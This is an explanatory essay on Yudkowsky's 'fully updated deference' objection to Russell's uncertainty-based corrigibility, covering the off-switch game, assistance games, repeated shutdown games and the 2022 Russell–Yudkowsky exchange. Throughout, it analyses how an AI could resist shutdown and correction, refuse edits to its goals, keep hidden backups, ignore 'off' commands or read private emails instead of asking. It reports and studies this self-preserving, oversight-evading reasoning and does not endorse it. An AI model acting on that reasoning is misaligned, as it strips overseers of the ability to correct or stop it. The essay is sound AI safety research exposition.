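# The problem of fully updated deference: Yudkowsky's critique of corrigibility based on uncertainty

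## How uncertainty about human values can make an AI accept being switched off

The problem of fully updated deference is an objection to one proposal for keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The proposal is to build an AI that tries to give people what they want but starts out unsure what that is. When someone tries to switch it off, the AI treats the attempt as evidence that its plan is bad and allows the shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that such an AI would better achieve its own goal by staying on, learning what it can about human values and then acting without asking.

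The proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his collaborators. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016. The center's stated goal, on its *About* page, is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years he had turned most of its research to making such AI safe. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved that problem.

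### Why an agent with a fixed goal resists shutdown

Both camps describe an AI using decision theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. This procedure doesn't include survival as a goal, but, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that is off can do nothing more to raise its utility, so under most utility functions it does better by staying on.

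*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, considers an agent that maximises one utility function and then learns that its programmers meant to give it another. Outcomes that suit the intended function score badly under the one the agent has, so the agent has a reason to block attempts to correct it, and perhaps to deceive the people making them. The paper calls an AI "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate its programmers, repairs safety measures that break (or at least reports the breakage), and preserves the programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

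Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks people have drawn too strong a conclusion from the argument that most goals favour survival. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and staying on can serve one goal while setting back another. This is a fair point about what AI systems will tend to do by default, but it leaves open how to design an agent that reliably accepts shutdown.

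One way to get an AI to accept being switched off is to reward it for shutting down. Soares and colleagues examined an agent with two utility functions, one for normal operation and one that rewards shutting down and takes over when somebody presses a shutdown button. If the reward is too small, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, possibly by doing something alarming. Setting the reward exactly right makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. That is better than hostility, but an indifferent agent has no reason of its own to keep the button working.

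The same authors considered leaving the agent uncertain about its utility function and dismissed the idea within a page. They imagined an AI that must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and learn by observation what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The programmers' mistake is in the rule by which the AI learns, and making the AI uncertain under that rule does not correct the mistake. Russell's group combined uncertainty with a different rule, under which the right answer is whatever the human actually values.

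### The off-switch game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general framework, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and only the human knows how good each outcome is. The robot starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to each possibility before it sees any evidence. Both players receive the same reward, the human's. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should come to want that person to have coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Because the robot's reward depends on something only the human knows, the robot has a reason to watch and ask, and the human has a reason to teach.

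In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) summarised the programme in three principles. The machine's objective is to help humans realise the future they prefer, the machine is explicitly uncertain what they prefer, and human behaviour is evidence of those preferences. He added, without qualification, that machines built this way "allow themselves to be switched off".

The result behind that claim concerns a very small assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the robot one action it might take, *a*, which is worth some amount Uₐ to the human. The human knows Uₐ and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

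- do *a* at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of Uₐ;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose *a* and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead (payoff Uₐ) or switches the robot off (payoff 0).

Waiting is what deference means here: the robot could act, and lets the human's decision stand instead. Its incentive to do so is the amount by which proposing beats the better of the other two options:

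Δ = E[value of proposing] − max(E[Uₐ], 0)

E stands for the expected value given the robot's beliefs. While Δ is positive, a working off switch is worth something to the robot.

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational human, who allows the action when Uₐ is zero or more and switches the robot off when it is negative. Δ is then never below zero. If the robot gives some probability both to *a* being good and to *a* being bad, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the single best move. To see why, compare waiting with acting at once. In the cases where *a* is good the payoff is the same, and in the cases where *a* is bad the human's veto replaces a loss with zero. Now compare waiting with the robot switching itself off. In the bad cases the payoff is the same, and in the good cases the robot collects a gain it would have missed. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages:

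Δ = min( Pr(Uₐ > 0) × E[Uₐ | Uₐ > 0], Pr(Uₐ < 0) × E[−Uₐ | Uₐ < 0] )

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, which states that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. The robot learns from the human's decision whether Uₐ is positive or negative.

The argument works only if the human's decision depends on Uₐ. If a faulty relay instead cut the power at random, letting the action through with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[Uₐ], which is never more than the larger of E[Uₐ] and 0. An AI that models its overseer as a source of random interruptions therefore has no reason to wait for her decision.

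Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives a worked example that Neth (2025) retells and extends in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Alice's AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10, the midpoint. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Alice's veto prevents a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 to her on average.

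Neth then moves the range to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks, but the margin has dropped from 8 to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found the same pattern when the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. As the curve narrows towards a single value, Δ falls to zero. The robot's incentive to defer is only as large as the value of what it expects to learn from the human's decision.

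### When the human can make mistakes

A corollary in the same paper covers a robot that is certain what the human wants. If the human never errs, she will do what the robot would have done, so the robot is indifferent between waiting for her and acting. If she might err, waiting can only make the expected outcome worse. Say Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 40 to Alice, and there is a 5% chance that she turns it down by mistake. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 38 on average, so Rob books. Since every real overseer makes some mistakes, a robot that is certain what its overseer wants has a reason to bypass her.

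Sometimes an AI is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. It is clear what the car should do, and a toddler is a poor judge of driving.

For the cases in between, they model a human who errs more often when little is at stake. She lets the action through with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Uₐ/β)), where β measures her unreliability. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. If the robot's belief about Uₐ is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

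Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply her probability of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow her interests. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. In the toddler's case, σ is small, π′ is close to zero and μ is positive, so Δ is negative and the car drives on. If μ were negative instead, the car would switch itself off.

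Under the formula, a designer can make the robot more deferential by making it more uncertain, but exaggerating its uncertainty makes it less helpful. In the paper's calculations, the robot is most useful to its owner when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Past that point, Δ keeps rising while usefulness falls, and the fall is steeper when the robot has eight actions to choose from than when it has one.

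### Later limits on the theorem

I. J. Good's theorem about free information, proved in 1967, requires an agent to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real AI systems would meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can have good reason to turn down free information, because information is sometimes misleading, and designers may well want an AI to be cautious in this way. Exact probabilistic updating is also computationally intractable, so an AI could at best approximate it, and an AI that gives any probability to updating wrongly will face some situation in which refusing information maximises expected utility. Neth does not establish how often such situations would come up.

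His other objection assumes only that people's answers are sometimes unreliable. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and Alice's answer is wrong with some small probability ε, because she is lying or fooling herself or because Rob misheard, then asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking outright is worth 40, so Rob does better not to ask once ε passes about 1.2%. In Russell's version, where the range is −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking outright is worth 10, so Rob keeps asking until ε reaches about 31%. Whether Rob defers therefore depends on its prior, and Neth suspects that people who cannot write down the right utility function will find it equally hard to write down the right prior.

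The example also shows the difference between listening to Alice and deferring to her. If ε is 2%, then even after Alice says no, there is still roughly a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel. Because the possible gains are so much larger than the possible losses, booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob would book whatever she said if it were free to choose. Listening to Alice never lowers Rob's expected payoff, but having to obey her does in this example. The difference doesn't matter in the original game, where her answer is perfectly reliable and so always worth obeying.

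*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2025 conference paper by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, keeps the human perfectly rational but drops the assumption that she knows everything the AI knows. In its main example, an AI has written a program to delete some files. The program suits either the old version of the operating system or the new one. Only the AI knows which program it has written, and only the human knows which system she is running. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the AI always asks before running the program, the human's best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI therefore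 does best by bypassing the human half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither makes an error.

Telling the human more might seem the obvious remedy. In a variant with three equally likely system versions and two equally likely programs, it has the opposite effect. The payoffs for running the program are these:

| Human's system | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
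| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI does best by asking every time, for an average payoff of 1. When she can see the whole number, it does best by running program A without asking and asking only about B, which raises the average to 4/3. If it asked about both, a human on version 1.0 could not tell the useful program from the one that lowers her payoff by 5, and would have to refuse both. Because the AI asks only about B, she knows which program the question concerns and can use the full version number to decide.

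Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI can always defer at no loss if it knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows, and that it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant beyond what the AI knows. In all these games, bypassing the human raises her average payoff, so whether it counts as a failure depends on whether the payoff captures everything she cares about. They think it often would not.

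The approach still has defenders. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that when a human has limited rationality, an AI will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility function.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors themselves noted a further weakness on the last page of their paper. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about Uₐ. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as a third condition for deference, next to well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. If the robot has other sources, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from them, and only then decide whether to act. Suppose Rob could work out from Alice's old emails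 exactly what the hotel is worth to her. In Russell's version of the case, reading them and then deciding alone would be worth 18, the same as asking her. If Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, reading the emails would be worth more than asking.

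## Yudkowsky's argument that the AI would stay on, learn and stop deferring

An AI that reads Alice's emails to avoid having to ask her is a small example of the problem Yudkowsky raises. He sets out his full objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that carries much of his writing on AI alignment. The article describes the state of research as of 2017.

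The article uses V for what humans really value and U for the utility function the AI counts as correct. If the best outcome by U is bad by V, the AI has reason to resist correction, as in the case Soares and colleagues described. Some differences between U and V are harmless. U and V might rank middling outcomes differently but have the same best outcome, or the AI might expect to lose more by resisting than it could gain. Yudkowsky is concerned with differences large enough to be worth resisting over.

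### Five policies, and why shutdown can win

Yudkowsky first makes the case for the proposal. The AI would accept shutdown for the same reason people would order it, which is that the AI may have the wrong goal and people know something about the right one that it doesn't. He represents the AI's uncertainty with a "meta-utility function", a probability distribution over utility functions together with a rule for how evidence changes it. His example has three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each with a starting probability of 1/3.

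He also assumes that no single outcome is close to the best for all three candidates, so the AI can't satisfy them all at once. He further assumes that the AI believes human behaviour depends on which candidate is correct. If U₂ is correct, for example, the AI expects people left to themselves to pursue something close enough to U₂ to do fairly well by it.

Now suppose the AI comes to favour U₁ and starts acting on it, and its programmers walk towards the shutdown button. Given what the AI believes about people, they wouldn't do that if U₁ were correct. It therefore rules out U₁ and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of 50% each. Yudkowsky first allows it five policies:

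1. keep optimising U₁;
2. switch to optimising U₂;
3. switch to optimising U₃;
4. optimise the average of U₂ and U₃, weighted by their current probabilities;
5. shut down and let people pursue whatever they value.

Write u for the best outcome the AI can reach under policy 4, and v₂ and v₃ for the outcomes people would reach by themselves if U₂ or U₃ were correct. The AI prefers shutdown to acting whenever

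0.5 × U₂(u) + 0.5 × U₃(u) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃)

The article gives no figures, so these are only illustrative. Suppose the AI's best outcome for U₂ scores 100 on U₂ and 0 on U₃, its best outcome for U₃ scores the reverse, and no compromise averages more than 50. People left alone score 60 on whichever function is correct. Acting now is then worth 50 to the AI and shutting down is worth 60, so it shuts down. People are much worse than the AI at getting what they aim for, but they do better here because they aim at the right thing.

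Shutting down doesn't score highest for every set of candidate utility functions. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is uncertain whether to maximise paperclips or staples. A universe filled half with each would score better on the average of the two than anything people are likely to do, so this AI would fill the universe that way rather than shut down. He thinks a realistic meta-utility function would cover a far wider range of candidates than three, which would make compromises worse and people's knowledge of the right target more valuable.

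### The sixth policy

The trouble comes when the AI considers one more option, which is to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as it can about which function is correct, and then optimise the result. Let q be the chance that it ends up with the right function. The options now compare as follows:

| What the AI does | Score if U₂ is correct | Score if U₃ is correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
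| Optimise U₂ now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Optimise U₃ now | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, learn, then optimise | 100q | 100q | 100q |

Learning first beats shutdown once q exceeds 0.6. An AI that learned nothing would already have q = 0.5, so it doesn't need to learn much. If delay and the risk of a failed escape took, say, 20 points off the value of staying on, q would have to exceed 0.8. A capable AI could still easily reach that if it expects people to behave differently depending on the answer.

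The threshold is the human score divided by the AI's best score, so it falls as the AI becomes more capable. If the AI's best outcome scored more than 120 instead of 100, the AI wouldn't need to learn, because picking U₂ or U₃ at random would be worth more than the 60 it expects from people.

If U₂ or U₃ is V, people gain from this disobedience. With q at 0.9, they get 90 on average, compared with 60 from shutdown. They lose if neither function is V. Suppose U₂ counts only how long people live and U₃ counts only how much pleasure they feel. People left to themselves do tolerably on both counts. The best outcome by U₂ might be a world of sterile chambers where everyone lies unconscious for centuries, and the best by U₃ might be a short life on a euphoric drug. If ordinary human life scores 60 by V and each of these outcomes scores 0, people lose 60 points when the AI stays on, whatever q is.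 Learning more only helps the AI choose between the chambers and the drug.

Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a shorter version. In it, programmers celebrate having built an AI that optimises human preferences, and the AI announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about something people know, but only about the colour.

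### Hiding the answer from the AI

The sixth policy depends on learning, so a designer might try to build an AI that believes it can't find out which function is correct. Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI accepts shutdown because it expects people to get good results by U₂ if U₂ is correct and by U₃ if U₃ is correct. To do that, people must behave differently in the two cases, so an AI that watches them can tell which function is correct.

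It wouldn't help much either if people revealed their values only after the AI was off, because the AI could leave a copy of itself running to watch them. Yudkowsky counts hidden backups among the ways an AI could avoid an effective shutdown.

Suppose instead that people behave the same way in both cases and still score well on the correct function. In the illustration, one course of action would then score 60 on both U₂ and U₃. A compromise worth 60 would therefore exist, and an AI that is better than people at reaching its targets could probably find one worth 70, so it would have no reason to leave the job to them.

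The remaining possibility is uncertainty that has nothing to do with human behaviour and that no observation could settle. This gives the AI no reason to defer in the first place. At some point it will also conclude that it has learned all it can, and from then on it acts as if it had a single fixed utility function, the average of the remaining candidates weighted by their probabilities:

U_avg = P(1) × U₁ + P(2) × U₂ + P(3) × U₃

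An outcome that scores 80 on U₂ and 30 on U₃, at even odds, is worth 55 both to the uncertain AI and to an AI that is certain its goal is the average of the two. Since the values match for every outcome, the two AIs make the same choices. Russell's side accepts this equivalence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it well known that an agent can ignore uncertainty about its reward if it cannot reduce that uncertainty, and they designed the off-switch game around an agent that can reduce it. The two sides disagree about what happens once such an agent has finished learning.

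### Why the AI would resist before it has learned anything

Yudkowsky calls an AI "fully updated" when it has gathered all the evidence about its goal that it can reasonably get, and he uses T for the goal it has at that point. The AI averages over any remaining uncertainty, so T is an ordinary utility function. If T is far from V, a fully updated AI has the same reasons to resist shutdown as an AI that had T as its goal from the start.

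People may not be safe even while the AI still has a lot to learn, because it already has a reason to make sure it is still running when it finishes learning. At 50% each, it can't predict whether it will settle on U₂ or U₃, but it can predict that in either case it will prefer acting, worth 100, to being off, worth 60.

The article states this step more formally using two premises, efficiency and Bayesianism. Efficiency implies that if human observers can predict that the AI will end up wanting to run things without interference, a sufficiently advanced AI can too. Bayesianism implies that an agent that knows what it will conclude after seeing the evidence behaves as if it had already concluded it. Yudkowsky adds that the AI needn't be superhuman for this, since a very capable human could follow the reasoning, and perhaps something less capable than a human could as well.

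The comparison with an AI that already has T concerns only how the two respond to correction, and they could behave quite differently in other ways. An AI that still expected to learn a lot might ask questions, take advice and avoid drastic actions for a long time, which people could easily mistake for deference.

The same reasoning applies to edits. Suppose the programmers notice that U₂ and U₃ both leave out freedom, and they try to add a fourth candidate that includes it. The AI judges the edit by its current meta-utility function. After the edit it might pursue the fourth function, and the outcome would then score lower on whichever of U₂ and U₃ is correct. The AI therefore has a reason to refuse the edit, just as an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to refuse a new one. The programmers' request may well be evidence, but the AI can take it only as evidence for U₂ or U₃, because its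 starting beliefs give the fourth function zero probability.

### What would follow if the AI learned the right goal

Yudkowsky grants that the problem arises only if T is far from V. Designers who knew how to write a meta-utility function that reliably led to V wouldn't need corrigibility, and could let the AI improve itself at any speed. They might not even need to build in caution for the learning period, since they could tell the young AI that the universe is fragile and that it would do better to wait another month before trying anything large.

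Yudkowsky doesn't think this is hopeless. A rule for learning human values could be far simpler than a full description of them, because the AI can discover the details. But in 2017 he knew of no formal proposal for such a rule that had survived its first criticisms. He mentions one informal candidate, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He saw no way to write it as a simple function of what an AI can observe.

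His conclusion therefore depends on T being far from V, which he expected for the meta-utility functions that anyone knew how to write down. In that case, uncertainty "may not make progress on corrigibility" in sufficiently advanced AI. Someone more optimistic about learning rules could accept every earlier step and still reject the conclusion.

### Doubt that survives learning

Yudkowsky still regards uncertainty about the goal as necessary, since an AI without it can't represent the idea that its goal is a wrong guess. But he thinks the AI also needs to infer, when people try to shut it down, that acting on even its fully updated view of the goal would be worse than what people would do without the AI. The programmers believe this about the AI, and the aim is for the AI to believe it too.

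The AI treats everything it learns as a reason to revise its view, and then trusts the revised view. If it sees people approaching the button, it takes that into account and again expects good results from acting on its conclusions. Making the AI pessimistic about its own judgement is not enough to fix this. With two candidates left, an AI that expected to pick the wrong one 70% of the time could reverse its answer and expect to be right 70% of the time. For the pessimism to work, the AI would have to believe that the reversed answer would be wrong as well.

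Yudkowsky compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. A traveller must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will die in one of the two cities. Death, an excellent predictor, has told the traveller that their final choice will be the wrong one. Deciding on either city then becomes a reason to choose the other. A corrigible AI would be in a similar position, because any conclusion it reached about its goal would be mistaken, even one that took this into account. Unlike the traveller, it would have one safe choice, which is to shut down.

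The comparison is a suggestion for research. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the traveller's problem well, but they handle it in different ways, and Yudkowsky says it isn't clear that any of them gives reasoning that designers could adapt for an AI.

### A repeated off-switch game

The Arbital article doesn't model how the AI interacts with people over time. A simple model appears in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post by CHAI researcher Rachel Freedman and a co-author on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In the original off-switch game, the AI has only one round, so it gives up nothing by switching off after a veto. The post extends the game to many rounds, in which the human can tell the AI to shut down but can't force it to.

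In their example there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. Action *a* is worth −1 each time and action *b* is worth 1, but only the human knows this. In the first round the AI proposes *a*, the human says "off", and the AI correctly concludes that *a* is bad. It would shut down if the game had only one round. With 99 rounds left and no knowledge of *b*, it does better to ignore the instruction, skip the rest of the round, and propose *b* in the next one. It loses nothing if the human refuses, and can collect 99 points by the end if she approves.

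This game is a small version of Yudkowsky's sixth policy. One large difference is that the AI's payoff is the human's own payoff, so she also gains 99 points when it ignores her. The example therefore shows that an AI can have a reason to disobey even when nothing is wrong with its goal, but not the harm that Yudkowsky expects when T is far from V.

Freedman and her co-author fix the game by letting the human say "wait" as well as "off". A rational human says "wait" if the proposed action is bad but another would be good, and "off" only if none of the AI's possible actions would be good. The AI then gains nothing by staying on after "off". This works because the AI now learns from "off" about every action instead of one, so the human has to know the value of everything the AI might later propose.

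The repair also depends on the human not making mistakes. Suppose the AI thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, and that the human wrongly says "off" instead of "wait" 10% of the time when *b* is good. After hearing "off", the AI still gives *b* about a 9% chance of being good. If *b* is bad, proposing it does no harm as long as she reliably refuses bad actions. If she approves *b* nine times in ten when it is good, proposing it is worth about 8 points on average (0.09 × 0.9 × 99), while shutting down is worth 0, so the AI stays on. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a small error rate can be enough to keep the AI on when many rounds remain and disobedience carries no penalty.

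Freedman and her co-author expect human error to grow with the length of the plans people judge. One remedy is to approve only plans in which the AI asks before each small step, since small steps are easier to evaluate. A commenter on the post doubted that small steps are always safe to judge, such as when someone is asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection. Freedman shared the concern. The same job can be described as "make paperclips", "build a factory" or "bend this piece of wire", and she knows of no general way to choose the right scale.

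Asking about every step also takes up the human's time. A household robot that asked whether it should shut off before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate would be nearly useless. The best policy is to ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption, so the AI will sometimes act without giving anyone a chance to object. It may still shut down when told to. The post leaves open whether that counts as corrigible, and its co-author says they wouldn't want an assistant that met the strict standard.

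*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also models a game with many rounds but makes obedience part of the definition of corrigibility. A policy is corrigible only if the game moves to a permanent shutdown state as soon as either party chooses "off". The AI's obedience therefore doesn't have to come from its uncertainty about what the human wants.

Freedman and her co-author think the failures in their own game may be mild. The AI that ignores "off" pauses or asks about something else instead of doing *a*. They suggest that researchers treat corrigibility as a matter of degree and work out how much of it is needed to prevent catastrophe. In the comments, Freedman narrowed the claim, saying that some of the disobedient behaviour in the examples is close to corrigible, but that she wasn't claiming assistance games produce such behaviour in general.

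The AI in these examples drops action *a* because it interprets the veto correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already described cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the AI's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Freedman's co-author gives an everyday example, in which an AI has become certain that you love vanilla ice cream. It won't change its mind when you beg for chocolate, because it may decide that you are embarrassed to admit to such plain tastes.

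## The 2022 exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, and the views of CHAI researchers

Russell doubts that a properly designed AI would ever become certain of something false, as the AI in the ice cream example does. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in October 2022, in response to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on fully updated deference. Russell made three main objections to the post, Yudkowsky answered each, and Alexander published excerpts from both at the end of it.

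### Whether anyone can build such an AI

Alexander had relayed Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody knows how to make a modern AI uncertain about human values. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network towards whatever scores well, and this process has no obvious place for an instruction like "be unsure what people want". Yudkowsky's example is an AI instructed to make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. It would look at snow and then make paperclips, but he says nobody knows how to give an AI that instruction.

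Russell replied that this is true, at most, of AIs based on deep learning. Rule-based systems exist, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combines a trained network with an old-fashioned tree search.

Yudkowsky agreed that developers can train some opaque systems to pursue simple, crisp goals in artificial environments. But he argued that they don't know whether a system trained like MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, would stick to its goal if it became generally intelligent and began building other AIs. They also can't specify goals about the outside world. They can reward a system for making a webcam image look a certain way, but they can't direct it at the actual paperclips in front of the webcam. Human judges could say what counts as a paperclip, but only if the system couldn't fool or hurt them and didn't need more judgements than people could supply.

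At the time, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues (2025), extended AlphaZero to a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In the game, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one. A standard training method failed because most of the assistant's early moves were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next move, and uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

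With this assistant, a simulated builder needed 179 actions instead of 245, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They were impressed that it could learn from corrections, such as by removing other misplaced blocks after someone broke one or two.

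This supports Russell's point about combining search with deep learning. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about the outside world, because the goal is a grid of blocks in an environment the programmers fully understand. The game also has no off switch. In one variant, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct moves, and warned that this could be dangerous. Such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

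### Learning values instead of writing them down

Alexander had also argued that if an AI infers human values from behaviour, its designers still have to write down the right rule for inferring them. For example, he had spent the day writing and rewriting the post, and an AI using a bad rule might conclude that he values writing and deleting articles.

Russell answered that nobody can work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, but a programmer can write an algorithm that finds it and prove the algorithm correct. He said that by Alexander's reasoning, all of computer science would only move problems up a level.

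Yudkowsky agreed that learning values is progress towards what he calls a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgement of what is good and isn't built to accept shutdown. But he didn't think it helps people correct an AI. In his view, if the rule for learning values leads the AI to a goal people don't want, the AI will pursue it anyway, even though it learned the goal by studying people. He allowed that an AI might learn corrigibility itself in a similar way, but that wasn't the proposal under discussion.

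The square-root comparison is a good reply to Alexander, but it depends on a proof that the rule for learning values is correct. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it. To prove the rule correct, designers would need a definition of human values to check its results against, and they don't have one.

### When the AI stops asking

Russell's third objection was that the AI would let people switch it off. It starts with a weak prior, and its beliefs converge gradually. As long as it can learn more, it will choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing.

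Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop exploring once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He also repeated that the AI can foresee this point and will defend itself in advance.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model assistant that uses this kind of stopping rule. The assistant keeps a short list of guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it simulates the possible answers, estimates how much they would improve its next action, and subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading and replying. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once. On a set of household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained specifically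 to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. An assistant that always asked did slightly worse, so stopping early was sensible here. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the new assistant often acted first and let them object. That is reasonable for household chores, but it relies on the user still being able to correct the assistant after it acts.

Filan (2021) had already raised the issue in a podcast interview with Hadfield-Menell, the off-switch paper's first author. Filan suggested that an AI would at some point have learned everything that human behaviour could teach it. Hadfield-Menell answered that this isn't necessarily true if people's preferences change over time. He added that an AI that had inferred those preferences correctly wouldn't need an off switch. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that end up behaving as fully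 rational agents. If people's preferences change, the AI would have a reason to keep watching them, but it could do so without obeying them.

### Would the AI ask permission to keep observing?

Russell's strongest reply applies a theorem from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to Yudkowsky's example. By that theorem, an AI never loses by asking a rational human first. Russell said the action in the example is "do nothing, keep observing", so the AI would propose that too. He saw no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, the AI can't be certain that people will allow it, so it will ask.

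The two sides make different assumptions about the human. In the off-switch game, the human refuses an action only if it is bad according to U, the function the AI is trying to maximise. In the Arbital article, people pursue a different function, V, and Yudkowsky assumes only that what they achieve is "pretty good" according to U. They may therefore refuse something that U favours.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. In the earlier illustration, with a 90% chance of learning the right function, staying on was worth 90 to the AI and shutting down was worth 60, a gain of 30. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is blocking train tracks, in which case staying on is 20 worse than shutting down. Relative to shutdown, the AI's options are worth:

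- 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 20 = 25 if it stays on without asking;
- 0.9 × 30 = 27 if it asks a human who refuses only when staying on is bad by U;
- 27 × (1 − s) if it asks a human who also refuses a fraction s of the time when staying on is good by U.

The AI asks the first human, as Russell expects, but it asks the second only if s is below about 7%. If people knew that the AI would end up choosing between the sterile chambers and the euphoric drug, they would refuse every time. Asking them would then be worth 0, so the AI would stay on without asking.

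An AI can be very unsure what its goal is and still be sure that it should stay on. Without the train tracks, for example, the AI doesn't know whether U₂ or U₃ is correct, but staying on is worth 30 more on average in either case. Even the first human's answer can't change its decision, so its incentive to ask, Δ, is zero, and any chance of a refusal makes it negative.

Observing may also be harmless in itself, as Russell supposes, while what the AI later does with the knowledge is not.

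In a correctly specified assistance game, U and V are the same, and Russell's reply works. If the designers have made a mistake and U differs from V, the outcome depends on what the AI believes about people. An AI that wrongly believed people refuse only what is bad according to U would still wait for their answer, but it would keep expecting approval and getting refusals. If none of its candidate functions could explain the refusals, it would probably come to see them as errors, and it would then have a reason to stop asking.

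### How wrong the learned goal could be

Russell thought Yudkowsky's side had misunderstood the proposal. In his view, the AI could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers gave it an absurd prior, in which people want the universe filled with paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has probability zero. He said the objection only repeats the familiar point that an AI with a fixed goal won't want to be switched off.

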